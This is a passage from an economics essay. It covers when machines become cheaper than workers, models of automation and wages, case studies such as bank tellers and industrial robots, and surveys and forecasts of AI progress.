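where a is the overall productivity of the economy, b is an average of machine costs across all jobs, and ρ measures how much people prefer to consume now rather than later. The long-run growth rate is a / (b(1 + ρ)) − 1. If a/b is 1.5 and ρ is 0.2, the economy grows by 25% in each period, which is the lifetime of a machine. If a/b is 1.2 or less, wages stop rising and many jobs never reach the break-even point. Monopolies also slow the process, because they keep more of the economy's income as profit and leave less for wages.

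Zeira assumes that workers are identical, so a displaced brickmaker can become an electrician at once. He also assumes that machines are always too expensive for some jobs, so there is always work that people can do more cheaply.

### Why a barely profitable machine is bad for wages

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, describe one effect that reduces the demand for labour and two that increase it. What they call the displacement effect reduces demand when machines take over tasks. Cheaper production raises output, which increases the demand for labour in other tasks. The reinstatement effect, also their term, increases demand when new tasks appear in which people have an advantage over machines. They attribute the slow growth of US employment in the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, fewer new tasks and weaker productivity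 growth.

The balance depends on how much cheaper the machine is. Imagine an economy in which 1,000 workers and a fixed stock of machinery produce $100 million a year. Workers receive 60% of this, or $60,000 each. Machines then take over tasks that account for 1% of all spending. Assume every displaced worker finds another job and buyers keep spending the same share of their income on each task.

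| | Machine costs 5% less than the workers | Machine costs 90% less |
|---|---|---|
| Output | $100.03 million | $102.31 million |
| Workers' share of output | 59% | 59% |
| Average pay | $59,020 | $60,360 |

The workers' share falls by the same amount in both cases. But with the cheaper machine, buyers get nearly ten times as much of the automated work for the same money, and output grows enough to raise average pay. On these assumptions, pay rises only if the machine costs less than about 18% of what the workers cost.

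A machine that has just passed the break-even point is therefore the worst kind for wages, because it displaces as many workers as a much cheaper one would but saves almost nothing. If its price keeps falling, workers gain from the extra output and lose nothing more, since the machine already does those tasks. The example leaves out new tasks and new investment, both of which would help wages recover.

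Economists call barely profitable machines "so-so" technologies, and industrial robots may have been among them. In *Do robots boost productivity?*, Schneider (2025) gathered more than 1,800 estimates from 85 studies and concluded that robots have so far raised productivity slightly at best. He also found strong signs that researchers publish favourable results more readily than unfavourable ones.

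### Bank tellers and cash machines

US banks began installing cash machines in the 1970s and added them rapidly from the mid-1990s. According to *Toil and Technology* (Bessen 2015), a typical urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. Because branches became cheaper to run, banks opened more of them to compete for customers, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%. The remaining tellers handled less cash and spent more time selling the bank's other services. Bessen concludes that the number of teller jobs did not fall.

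His own figures don't quite support this for urban branches. A hundred branches with 20 tellers each employ 2,000 people, while 143 branches with 13 each employ 1,859, or 7% fewer. Either teller jobs grew outside the cities or the estimates are rough. Cash machines may also not be the only reason banks opened new branches, since Congress made it easier in 1994 for banks to expand into other states.

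The recovery in teller jobs did not last. The number of US tellers rose from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 by 2010, according to the University of Michigan. In *Tellers*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts 339,200 in 2025 and projects a further fall of 13% by 2035, mainly because people bank online and banks are closing branches. Vanguard's chief economist argues in Fortune (2026) that mobile banking automated the whole trip to the bank, whereas the cash machine had automated only one task. The share of customers who did most of their banking at a branch fell from 36% in 2007 to 9% by 2025, so cheaper branches could no longer protect tellers' jobs.

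An occupation can therefore survive automation as long as lower costs bring in enough new customers. In the nineteenth century, power looms eliminated 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of factory weavers grew because people bought so much more cloth at the lower price. Weavers' pay rose sharply late in the century, but Bessen says factory wages had stagnated for decades before then, so many who worked through the change never received the higher pay.

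### Places with more robots

Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2020) compares US commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work. One more robot per thousand workers reduces the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. For someone on the US median wage of $50,980, that is a loss of about $214 a year. Before 1990, employment and wages in the zones that later got the most robots had followed similar trends to those elsewhere, which makes it less likely that robots went to places already in decline.

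MIT Sloan puts the national loss from robots at about 400,000 jobs, with a larger effect in the areas that install them. In an earlier version of the study, summarised in NBER's *Robots and Jobs in the US Labor Market* (2017), each new robot was associated with 5.6 fewer people employed locally. Local losses overstate the national loss because people elsewhere can buy the cheaper goods without losing their jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo have to make assumptions about trade between areas to estimate the national loss from local data, so the national figure is less certain.

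Germany's experience was different, although its factories use more robots per worker. *German Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2017) estimates that each robot eliminated two manufacturing jobs, about 275,000 in total between 1994 and 2014, but that new service jobs fully offset the loss. Robots did not make existing factory workers more likely to lose their jobs. A later version, *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth and colleagues, 2021), finds that many of these workers took on new tasks in the same plant, and that the loss fell mostly on young people who would otherwise have started work there. Among American telephone operators, by contrast, older women already in the job lost most.

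Germany's result may be closer to the norm. *Robots and wages* (2025) combines 2,468 estimates from 55 papers and finds an average effect on wages close to zero. It also finds that studies of the United States tend to be skewed towards negative results, so the American effect may be smaller than the best-known estimates. Particular towns could still have had large losses, but an average near zero gives little support to the idea that robots have been pushing wages up and so making the next robot worth buying.

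### If machines can do almost everything

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) drops Zeira's assumption that some jobs always remain too expensive to automate. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do every task a person can. The paper ranks tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and assumes that machines can do harder tasks as computing improves. As in Zeira's model, the economy needs all the tasks together.

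Labour stays scarce, and earns more than a machine would for the same work, as long as

K / L > Φ / (1 − Φ)

where K is the amount of work the existing machines can do, L is the amount people can do, and Φ is the share of tasks that machines are able to perform. If machines can do ten times as much work as people, labour remains scarce until Φ reaches 10/11, or 91%. Beyond that point there are too many people for the tasks that only people can do. Some of them go back to tasks that machines can also do, and everyone's wage falls to what a machine would earn.

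In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, K is 10, L is 1 and tasks are very poor substitutes for one another. Output and the wage are then

Y = [K⁻⁴Φ⁵ + L⁻⁴(1 − Φ)⁵]^(−1/4) and w = [(1 − Φ)Y / L]⁵

up to the 91% threshold, which gives these results:

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 |

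For most of the process, automation is very good for workers. By the time machines could do 80% of tasks, wages would have grown for a long time, with no sign that they were about to fall by 85%.

The table holds the stock of machines fixed. But firms invest, so K grows and the threshold moves up, and wages depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation. If there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, wages can keep rising. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages grow by about 2% a year when the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1% a year. Faster automation raises wage growth until the share shrinks by 9% a year. Between 9% and 18%, faster automation slows wage growth, and above 18% wages collapse. The 9% and 18% figures depend on assumed values for productivity and saving, so they are not forecasts.

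If human tasks do have a limit, wages collapse once machines reach it, however much people save. Korinek and Suh think a limit is possible because the brain's computing power is finite. They simulate four cases:

| Scenario | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| People's share of tasks shrinks by 1% a year and never runs out | Steady growth |
| Machines can do everything within 20 years | A small rise, then a collapse before the 20 years are up |
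| Machines can do everything within 5 years | A collapse after about 3 years |
| A burst of automation, after which some hard tasks remain | An early collapse, then a recovery from about year 9 |

With these parameters, the collapse leaves wages about 64% below their starting level. In the two cases of full automation, wages stay at that level while output grows by 18% a year.

Even an endless supply of human tasks may not keep wages rising. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, and give it a tenth of income, wages in the first scenario peak after about ten years. The shortage limits investment, which can no longer keep up with automation. A society could still keep labour scarce by reserving enough jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests.

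Acemoglu (2024), in *Capital and Wages*, questions whether investment reliably helps workers. With technology fixed, more capital always raises wages because each worker has more equipment. But abundant capital also encourages firms to automate more tasks, which can lower wages overall. In his growth model, wages rise in the long run, but a higher saving rate first lowers them and then slows their growth.

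The wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model is probably too abrupt. In the model, a machine does a task as well as a person as soon as it can do it at all, whereas the jenny, the dial telephone and the humanoid robot all worked before they were profitable to use. In *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), machines improve gradually as they collect data from each task. People keep some tasks for a long time because computing still costs more than their labour. If tasks are poor substitutes for one another, wages rise at first and then level off instead of collapsing. If firms can easily substitute one task for another, some tasks may never be automated and wages can grow without limit.

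### Comparative advantage while computing is scarce

On his economics blog Noahpinion, Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that people might keep their jobs even if AI did everything better. In his example, a unit of computing power can do $1,000 worth of doctoring or $2,000 worth of electrical engineering, while a human doctor does $200 worth of doctoring in an hour. The AI is five times as good a doctor, but its owner would give up $2,000 of engineering to earn $1,000 from medicine, so the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient. Economists say the human has a comparative advantage in medicine because she gives up less by doing it.

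This explains why people would have work, but it doesn't guarantee good pay. Since the AI does five times as much medical work as the doctor, no patient should pay her more than a fifth of what the computing power costs. At $2,000 a unit, that limit is $400, so she can charge the full $200. If new data centres bring the price down to $500, she can charge only $100. Everyone also has a job in Korinek and Suh's simulations, even after wages collapse.

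Smith replies that a richer society will keep finding more valuable uses for computing, so the price of computing will stay high. He adds that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, which should help keep computing scarce. He may be right about chips, but a routine task needs less computing each year as models become more efficient. This lowers the limit on pay for that task even if chip prices never fall.

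Smith also concedes that comparative advantage did not save horses. They were still useful for pulling things after the car arrived, but the city land they occupied and the time people spent on them had become worth more in other uses. People and data centres both need land and energy, so if AI's owners bid up the prices, a person could have a job and still be unable to live on the pay. He therefore favours limits on how much land and energy data centres can use.

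### The US labour market in late 2026

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, HRD America reported, though the number of jobs fell by 6,000 that month. A low rate means that most people who want work can find it, but the rate doesn't measure pay and leaves out people who have stopped looking. Wages could therefore fall a long way while unemployment stayed low.

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's December article on the bank's estimates. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off more than a million people in an ordinary month. The count relies on companies' own explanations, and some may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Others may use AI to hire fewer people without ever announcing a layoff. The drop in young workers that Dominski and colleagues found in occupations exposed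 to AI would not appear in this count. Goldman also estimates that data-centre construction employs 319,000 more people than the earlier trend would imply, so AI's direct effect on the number of jobs could be positive for now.

Labour's share of income looks more worrying. Employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and the International Business Times reported that 2026 may be the first full year with the share below half since records began in 1929. Displacement would reduce the share, but so would a rise in profits unrelated to AI. Workers can also earn more while their share falls, as they do with the cheaper machine in the invented economy. To separate these causes, economists would need to know which tasks machines have taken over and what happened to pay for the tasks people still do.

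Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, also see no big effect on employment so far. They suggest that AI agents do many tasks well but coordinate badly, so firms still need people to organise the work. In their model, pay depends heavily on colleagues. Six coders who form a firm earn 1.49 each, where 1 is the cost of running one AI agent. When six writers become available to team up with them, the coders earn 4.13 each, although their coding has not improved. If AI agents learned to coordinate, firms made up mostly of AI could drive such teams out of business, and jobs could disappear suddenly after years of little change.

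### How falling wages would slow automation

If automation pushed wages down, it would also delay the next round of automation. Suppose a machine costs $40,000 a year to own and run, and this cost falls by 5% a year. The labour it would replace costs $30,000 a year.

| Change in the cost of labour | Years until the machine breaks even |
|---|---|
| Rises by 3% a year | 3.6 |
| Stays the same | 5.6 |
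| Falls by 3% a year | 13.8 |
| Falls by 5% a year | Never |

Work that machines had already taken over could also return to people, as car washing did in Britain.

Automating one job might delay automation in another. If language models displace office clerks and many of them look for work as cleaners, cleaners' pay will fall, and a cleaning robot will have to become cheaper before it is worth buying. If AI instead raises pay in other jobs, cleaners' pay will rise too, and the robot will be worth buying sooner.

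## How well can the crossing date be predicted?

A simple formula gives the break-even times for the $40,000 machine, using the machine's cost relative to a worker's and how fast both costs are changing. But small errors in these inputs can shift the result by decades, and forecasters have often been wrong about when machines would be able to do a job at all.

### The formula

Suppose a machine costs c times as much as the labour it would replace. Its yearly cost falls at a rate f, and the cost of labour rises at a rate g. After t years, the machine costs

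c × e^(−(f + g)t)

times as much as the labour. The costs are equal when this reaches 1, which happens after

t = ln(c) / (f + g) years

| Yearly fall in the machine's cost (f) | Machine costs twice as much, wages rise 1% a year | Machine costs four times as much, wages rise 1% | Machine costs twice as much, wages rise 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 35 years | 69 years | 17 years |
| 5% | 12 years | 23 years | 9 years |
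| 30% | 2.2 years | 4.5 years | 2.1 years |

Someone who thinks a machine costs twice as much as a worker, when it costs four times as much, will expect it to break even in half the time it actually takes. Wage growth matters mainly where machines get cheaper slowly. Raising wage growth from 1% to 3% a year halves the wait for a machine whose cost falls by 1% a year, but shortens it by less than two months for one whose cost falls by 30% a year.

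The cost of a machine relative to a worker, c, is easy to misjudge because it depends on how fast the machine works. On a single shift, a Digit robot that works as fast as a person costs about 1.25 times as much as a warehouse worker. At half that speed, it costs 2.5 times as much for the same amount of work. If the robot's cost fell by 10% a year and wages rose by 3%, the faster robot would break even in less than two years and the slower one in about seven.

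### How the errors add up

Forecasters seldom know exactly how a machine's cost compares with a worker's, or how quickly either will change. Suppose the machine now costs between 1.5 and 3 times as much as the worker, its cost falls by 3% to 10% a year, and wages rise by 0% to 2% a year. The crossing date could then be anywhere from 3 to 37 years away.

How fast machines will get cheaper is especially hard to predict because the rate varies so much between technologies. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI hype* cites an OpenAI employee's estimate that AI model prices fell by 99% in 18 months, a drop that took solar power almost 40 years. That works out at average falls of about 95% a year for the models and 11% for solar.

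The formula also assumes that the machine's whole cost falls at one rate. Suppose a machine costs twice as much as a worker, and 40% of that is installation, which rises with wages. If the rest falls by 30% a year, the machine breaks even after almost six years instead of two. If installation made up half the cost, the machine would never break even, because installation alone would always cost as much as the worker. Industrial robots and vision systems have this problem because engineers' time accounts for much of their cost.

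The supply of workers is easier to predict than technology. The economist Hal Varian points out in a Stanford Graduate School of Business article that everyone who will be 40 in 30 years is already alive. He thinks the coming shortage of workers could be larger than the loss of jobs to machines. Forecasters must still estimate how the shortage will affect wages, which also depend on automation. Accurate wage forecasts are least helpful for predicting the crossing date where machines are getting cheaper fastest.

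### What the formula leaves out

The formula applies only to a machine that can already do the job. In the 1960s, growers could not have calculated a crossing date for picking strawberries, because there was no strawberry harvester at any price. A machine may also be nearly good enough for years without saving any money.

Costs can also jump, as they did in three cases that a trend line drawn a year earlier would have missed. Tomato pickers became scarce within a season when the United States excluded Mexican guest workers, and a tougher tomato made the harvester practical after a decade of failure. The US import ban on Chinese robots instead delays automation, because it keeps cheap humanoids out of American warehouses however quickly their prices fall.

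Machines can come into wide use long after the break-even point. Firms may need to reorganise their work, as AT&T did, and while prices are falling they have a reason to wait for a cheaper machine. Firms also have different values of c, so there is no single crossing date for a job. If the cost of a machine falls by 5% a year and wages rise by 1%, a firm where the machine now costs 1.2 times as much as its workers will break even in 3 years, while a firm where it costs six times as much will take 30.

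### Whether jobs go steadily or all at once

The same formula can be applied to the whole economy. Suppose the cost of machines relative to workers falls at a rate of 31% a year in every job. A job in which the machine now costs twice as much as the worker will cross in about 2 years. If the machine costs 20 times as much, the job will cross in about 10 years, at 200 times in about 17, and at 2,000 times in about 25. Each tenfold increase in the starting cost ratio adds about seven and a half years, so if jobs vary this widely, rapid progress in machines leads to a steady loss of jobs.

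In *Lognormal Jobs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson supposes that each job requires a certain amount of computing power before a machine can take it over, and that the logarithms of these amounts follow a bell curve. If computing power grows exponentially, machines then displace people at a roughly constant rate, with some bursts and lulls. He later described the requirements as spread "somewhat evenly over many orders of magnitude", in a passage quoted in Afflictor's *We Remain A Very Long Way From Being Able To Automate All*.

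A reader objected that the pace would not be constant, because a bell curve gets thicker towards the middle. Hanson agreed that the share of the original jobs lost each year would grow. But he said displaced workers move into the jobs that remain, so the share of workers displaced each year should stay about the same.

Another reply, in the comments on Overcoming Bias, is harder to answer. Seeing and moving use much of the human brain, and there was evolutionary pressure to keep brains small, so a machine probably can't do either with much less computing than a person uses. If many jobs depend on seeing and moving, those jobs all need a similar amount of computing. People who lose other work will also crowd into these jobs, and once machines have enough computing, there could be a "rapid flurry of automation" over about a decade.

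In the example above, if the machines for most jobs cost between 20 and 40 times as much as workers, almost no jobs would cross for ten years, and then most would cross within about two years.

Hanson answers that most jobs don't use most of a brain, so their requirements should vary widely. The commenter concedes that some jobs may need far less computing than people use for them, and that software may be a bigger obstacle than hardware.

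Past experience supports Hanson's view. The writer Martin Ford warned of a similar threshold in a book, but a review in Reason argued that computer prices had fallen dramatically for 70 years while the rate of job loss had held fairly steady. The Bureau of Labor Statistics examined occupations often cited as threatened by automation and found little sign of a general acceleration in job losses, either since 1999 or in its projections to 2029.

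However, this evidence can't settle the argument, because both sides would expect steady losses until machines reached the cluster. Hanson doesn't rule out a cluster. In a comment on Econlib (2011), he expected "a big sudden effect" within a century, though not soon.

Recent tests suggest that language models do many kinds of office work about equally well. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge the output of 41 models on more than 6,000 tasks that involve text. Averaged over all the models, 60% of the output was good enough to use without edits. The success rate ranged only from 50% in legal work to 69% in the written parts of installation and repair work. When a task took a person ten times as long, the success rate was 7 percentage points lower.

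The models improved gradually, and on nearly all of these tasks at the same time. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the success rate of the leading models rose from about 60% in mid-2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Across tasks of different lengths, the failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. At that pace, it would take about six and a half years to fall from 30% to 5%. A wave of automation in office work could therefore last most of a decade, even if the tasks are very similar.

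Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030. They consider this a fast scenario because progress could slow, though since their data end, models have improved faster than most forecasters expected. The projection covers only tasks that a language model could plausibly help with, which excludes physical work, and it doesn't measure whether the models would save money once someone has checked their output. The reply to Hanson now looks more convincing for office work than it did when he wrote, but cleaning and plumbing still seem much further from automation than bookkeeping does.

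### How the remaining tasks hold back growth

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate how fast automation has progressed. They had an AI research tool from OpenAI list the essential tasks in several US industries and estimate when machines took over each one. By this count, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. The list includes only work that people could already do in 1950, so it leaves out most of the tasks that have appeared since.

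Each year machines took over about 2% of the tasks that people still did. At that rate, people would still do half of today's human tasks in 35 years. Computer manufacturing automated about 4% a year and retail less than 2%.

Jones and Tonetti also find that machines have improved at their tasks at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If wages and the rental price of machines rose equally fast, a machine that costs twice as much as a worker would break even in about 14 years with a 5-point gap. But the estimate covers only tasks that machines already do, and machines may be improving more slowly at the rest.

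Fast automation need not mean fast growth. In the model, tasks are "weak links": the economy needs all of them, so those that improve slowly limit what it can produce. Suppose machines became infinitely good at tasks that account for a share s of the economy. Output would be multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.5, which reduces the formula to 1 / (1 − s). Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so infinitely productive software would add only about 2% to output. If the same happened to half of all labour, or a third of the economy, output would rise by 50%.

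In their main simulation, automation speeds up growth, but output is only 4% above its earlier trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060. If AI also makes research 25% more productive, the gain by 2040 rises to 22%. They warn that the paper is very preliminary and that its weakest part is the AI tool's estimate of how fast tasks were automated. If the true rate in private business was half the estimate, machines could be improving by as little as 1.2 percentage points a year more than people.

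In one simulated future, machines eventually do everything. In another, people always keep 3% of tasks, and a third falls in between. All three look almost identical for 75 years. It may therefore be hard to tell from economic growth over the next few decades whether people will run out of tasks, which determines whether wages collapse in Korinek and Suh's model.

Jones also co-wrote *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which allows for much faster change. It models three possible paths to 2030. In the mildest, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, the economy grows by 15% a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The paper leaves open which path is most likely.

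### Driverless taxis and trucks

Driverless vehicles are the best-known example of automation that was forecast too early. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year. In October 2020 Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public, but only in part of the Phoenix area. It has since expanded to other cities, but most taxis still have a human driver.

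The cost formula would have been of little use for self-driving vehicles. A truck that can drive itself for 99% of a route saves no labour if a driver has to come along for the other 1%, so the savings begin only when the truck can handle rare and difficult situations. People who extrapolated from impressive demonstrations underestimated how long that would take. Companies also have to prepare for each new city, which adds a fixed cost that doesn't show up in early tests on quiet roads.

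AI researchers seem to have become more cautious about when truck driving will be automated. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 and compared their answers with those from a year earlier. The expected dates for most milestones had moved earlier. According to *Thousand Authors*, a set of class slides about the survey, truck driving was the only milestone whose expected date had moved noticeably later.

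### When researchers expect machines to do every job

The same series of surveys asks researchers when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", which is close to asking when the last task will reach its break-even point. The table shows the year by which researchers, taken together, thought there was an even chance of this happening.

| Year of survey | Machines better and cheaper at every task | Machines better and cheaper at every occupation |
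|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | – |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The predicted date for tasks hardly changed in six years, then shifted by 13 years in a single year, after ChatGPT appeared. An older survey, Müller and Bostrom (2016), *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, had already produced a similar answer. Its experts saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050, though the definition and the respondents were different.

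Researchers' forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. They put the date when machines can do every occupation almost 70 years after the date when machines can do every task, even though machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the later date to the time firms need to put the technology into use, but respondents to both questions were instructed to consider feasibility, not adoption. Some may have ignored the instruction. Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason for the gap.

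Researchers' answers to the question about tasks also depended on how it was asked. Those asked for the year in which the chance of success would reach 50% gave one 17 years away, while those asked for the chance of success by certain years gave answers that put the 50% point 34 years away. This difference is the same as the effect of mistaking c = 2 for c = 4.

A single date therefore conveys too much confidence. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving a range instead. It combines the questions about tasks and occupations, and gives a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

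### Forecasts that expected too little

More recent forecasts have mostly underestimated progress, whereas Musk's overestimated it. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions about AI, including his own. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

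| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
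| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Effect on GDP and employment | No large effect yet (most forecasters) | No large effect yet |

The largest miss was in mathematics. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports that AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 thought it would take until about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, Live Science reported, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the seven, on the equations of fluid flow, which its AI agents had found. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

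Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues were wrong about the order as well as the date. They expected a robot to be able to wire a new house by about 2040, and AI to solve a Millennium problem ten years later. AI solved a Millennium problem first, and electricians still wire houses.

Todd gives one reason why people expect too little progress. On many tests, a rise from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, but it looks much smaller. Similarly, halving a machine's cost from eight times the worker's to four times is as much progress as halving it from twice the worker's to the same amount. No firm buys the machine after the first halving, so the progress is easy to overlook.

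His scoring is limited because it covers a short period and relies on questions he chose, many about tests on which AI happened to improve very fast. Not every forecast was too low. Todd expected leading AI companies to have revenue of $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 and now thinks that may be too high.

### Ability and adoption

The forecasts about tests were much further off than those about the use of AI at work, and the forecasts about the economy were roughly right. A machine's ability can improve as soon as its developer trains a better model. Use at work also depends on checking, connecting the model to a firm's software and changing how people work, which all take longer.

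*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a monthly survey in which Todd takes part, has separate questions about what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it and what effects it will have. This makes it possible to see which part of a forecast was wrong. Someone who expected slow progress and little effect on jobs was wrong about progress but right about jobs, perhaps by luck. If the economy is only lagging behind what AI can do, the jobs forecast will later prove wrong too.

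People who work closely with AI expect more of it than other workers do. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, report that more than half of Anthropic's staff think AI will be able to do at least 80% of their current job by 2030, compared with only 5% of US workers. Both groups could be right, because the question was about each person's own job and much of the work at an AI company is programming and research. Among people who already use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff say it cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of other US adults. But Anthropic sells AI, and its staff may be too confident about it.
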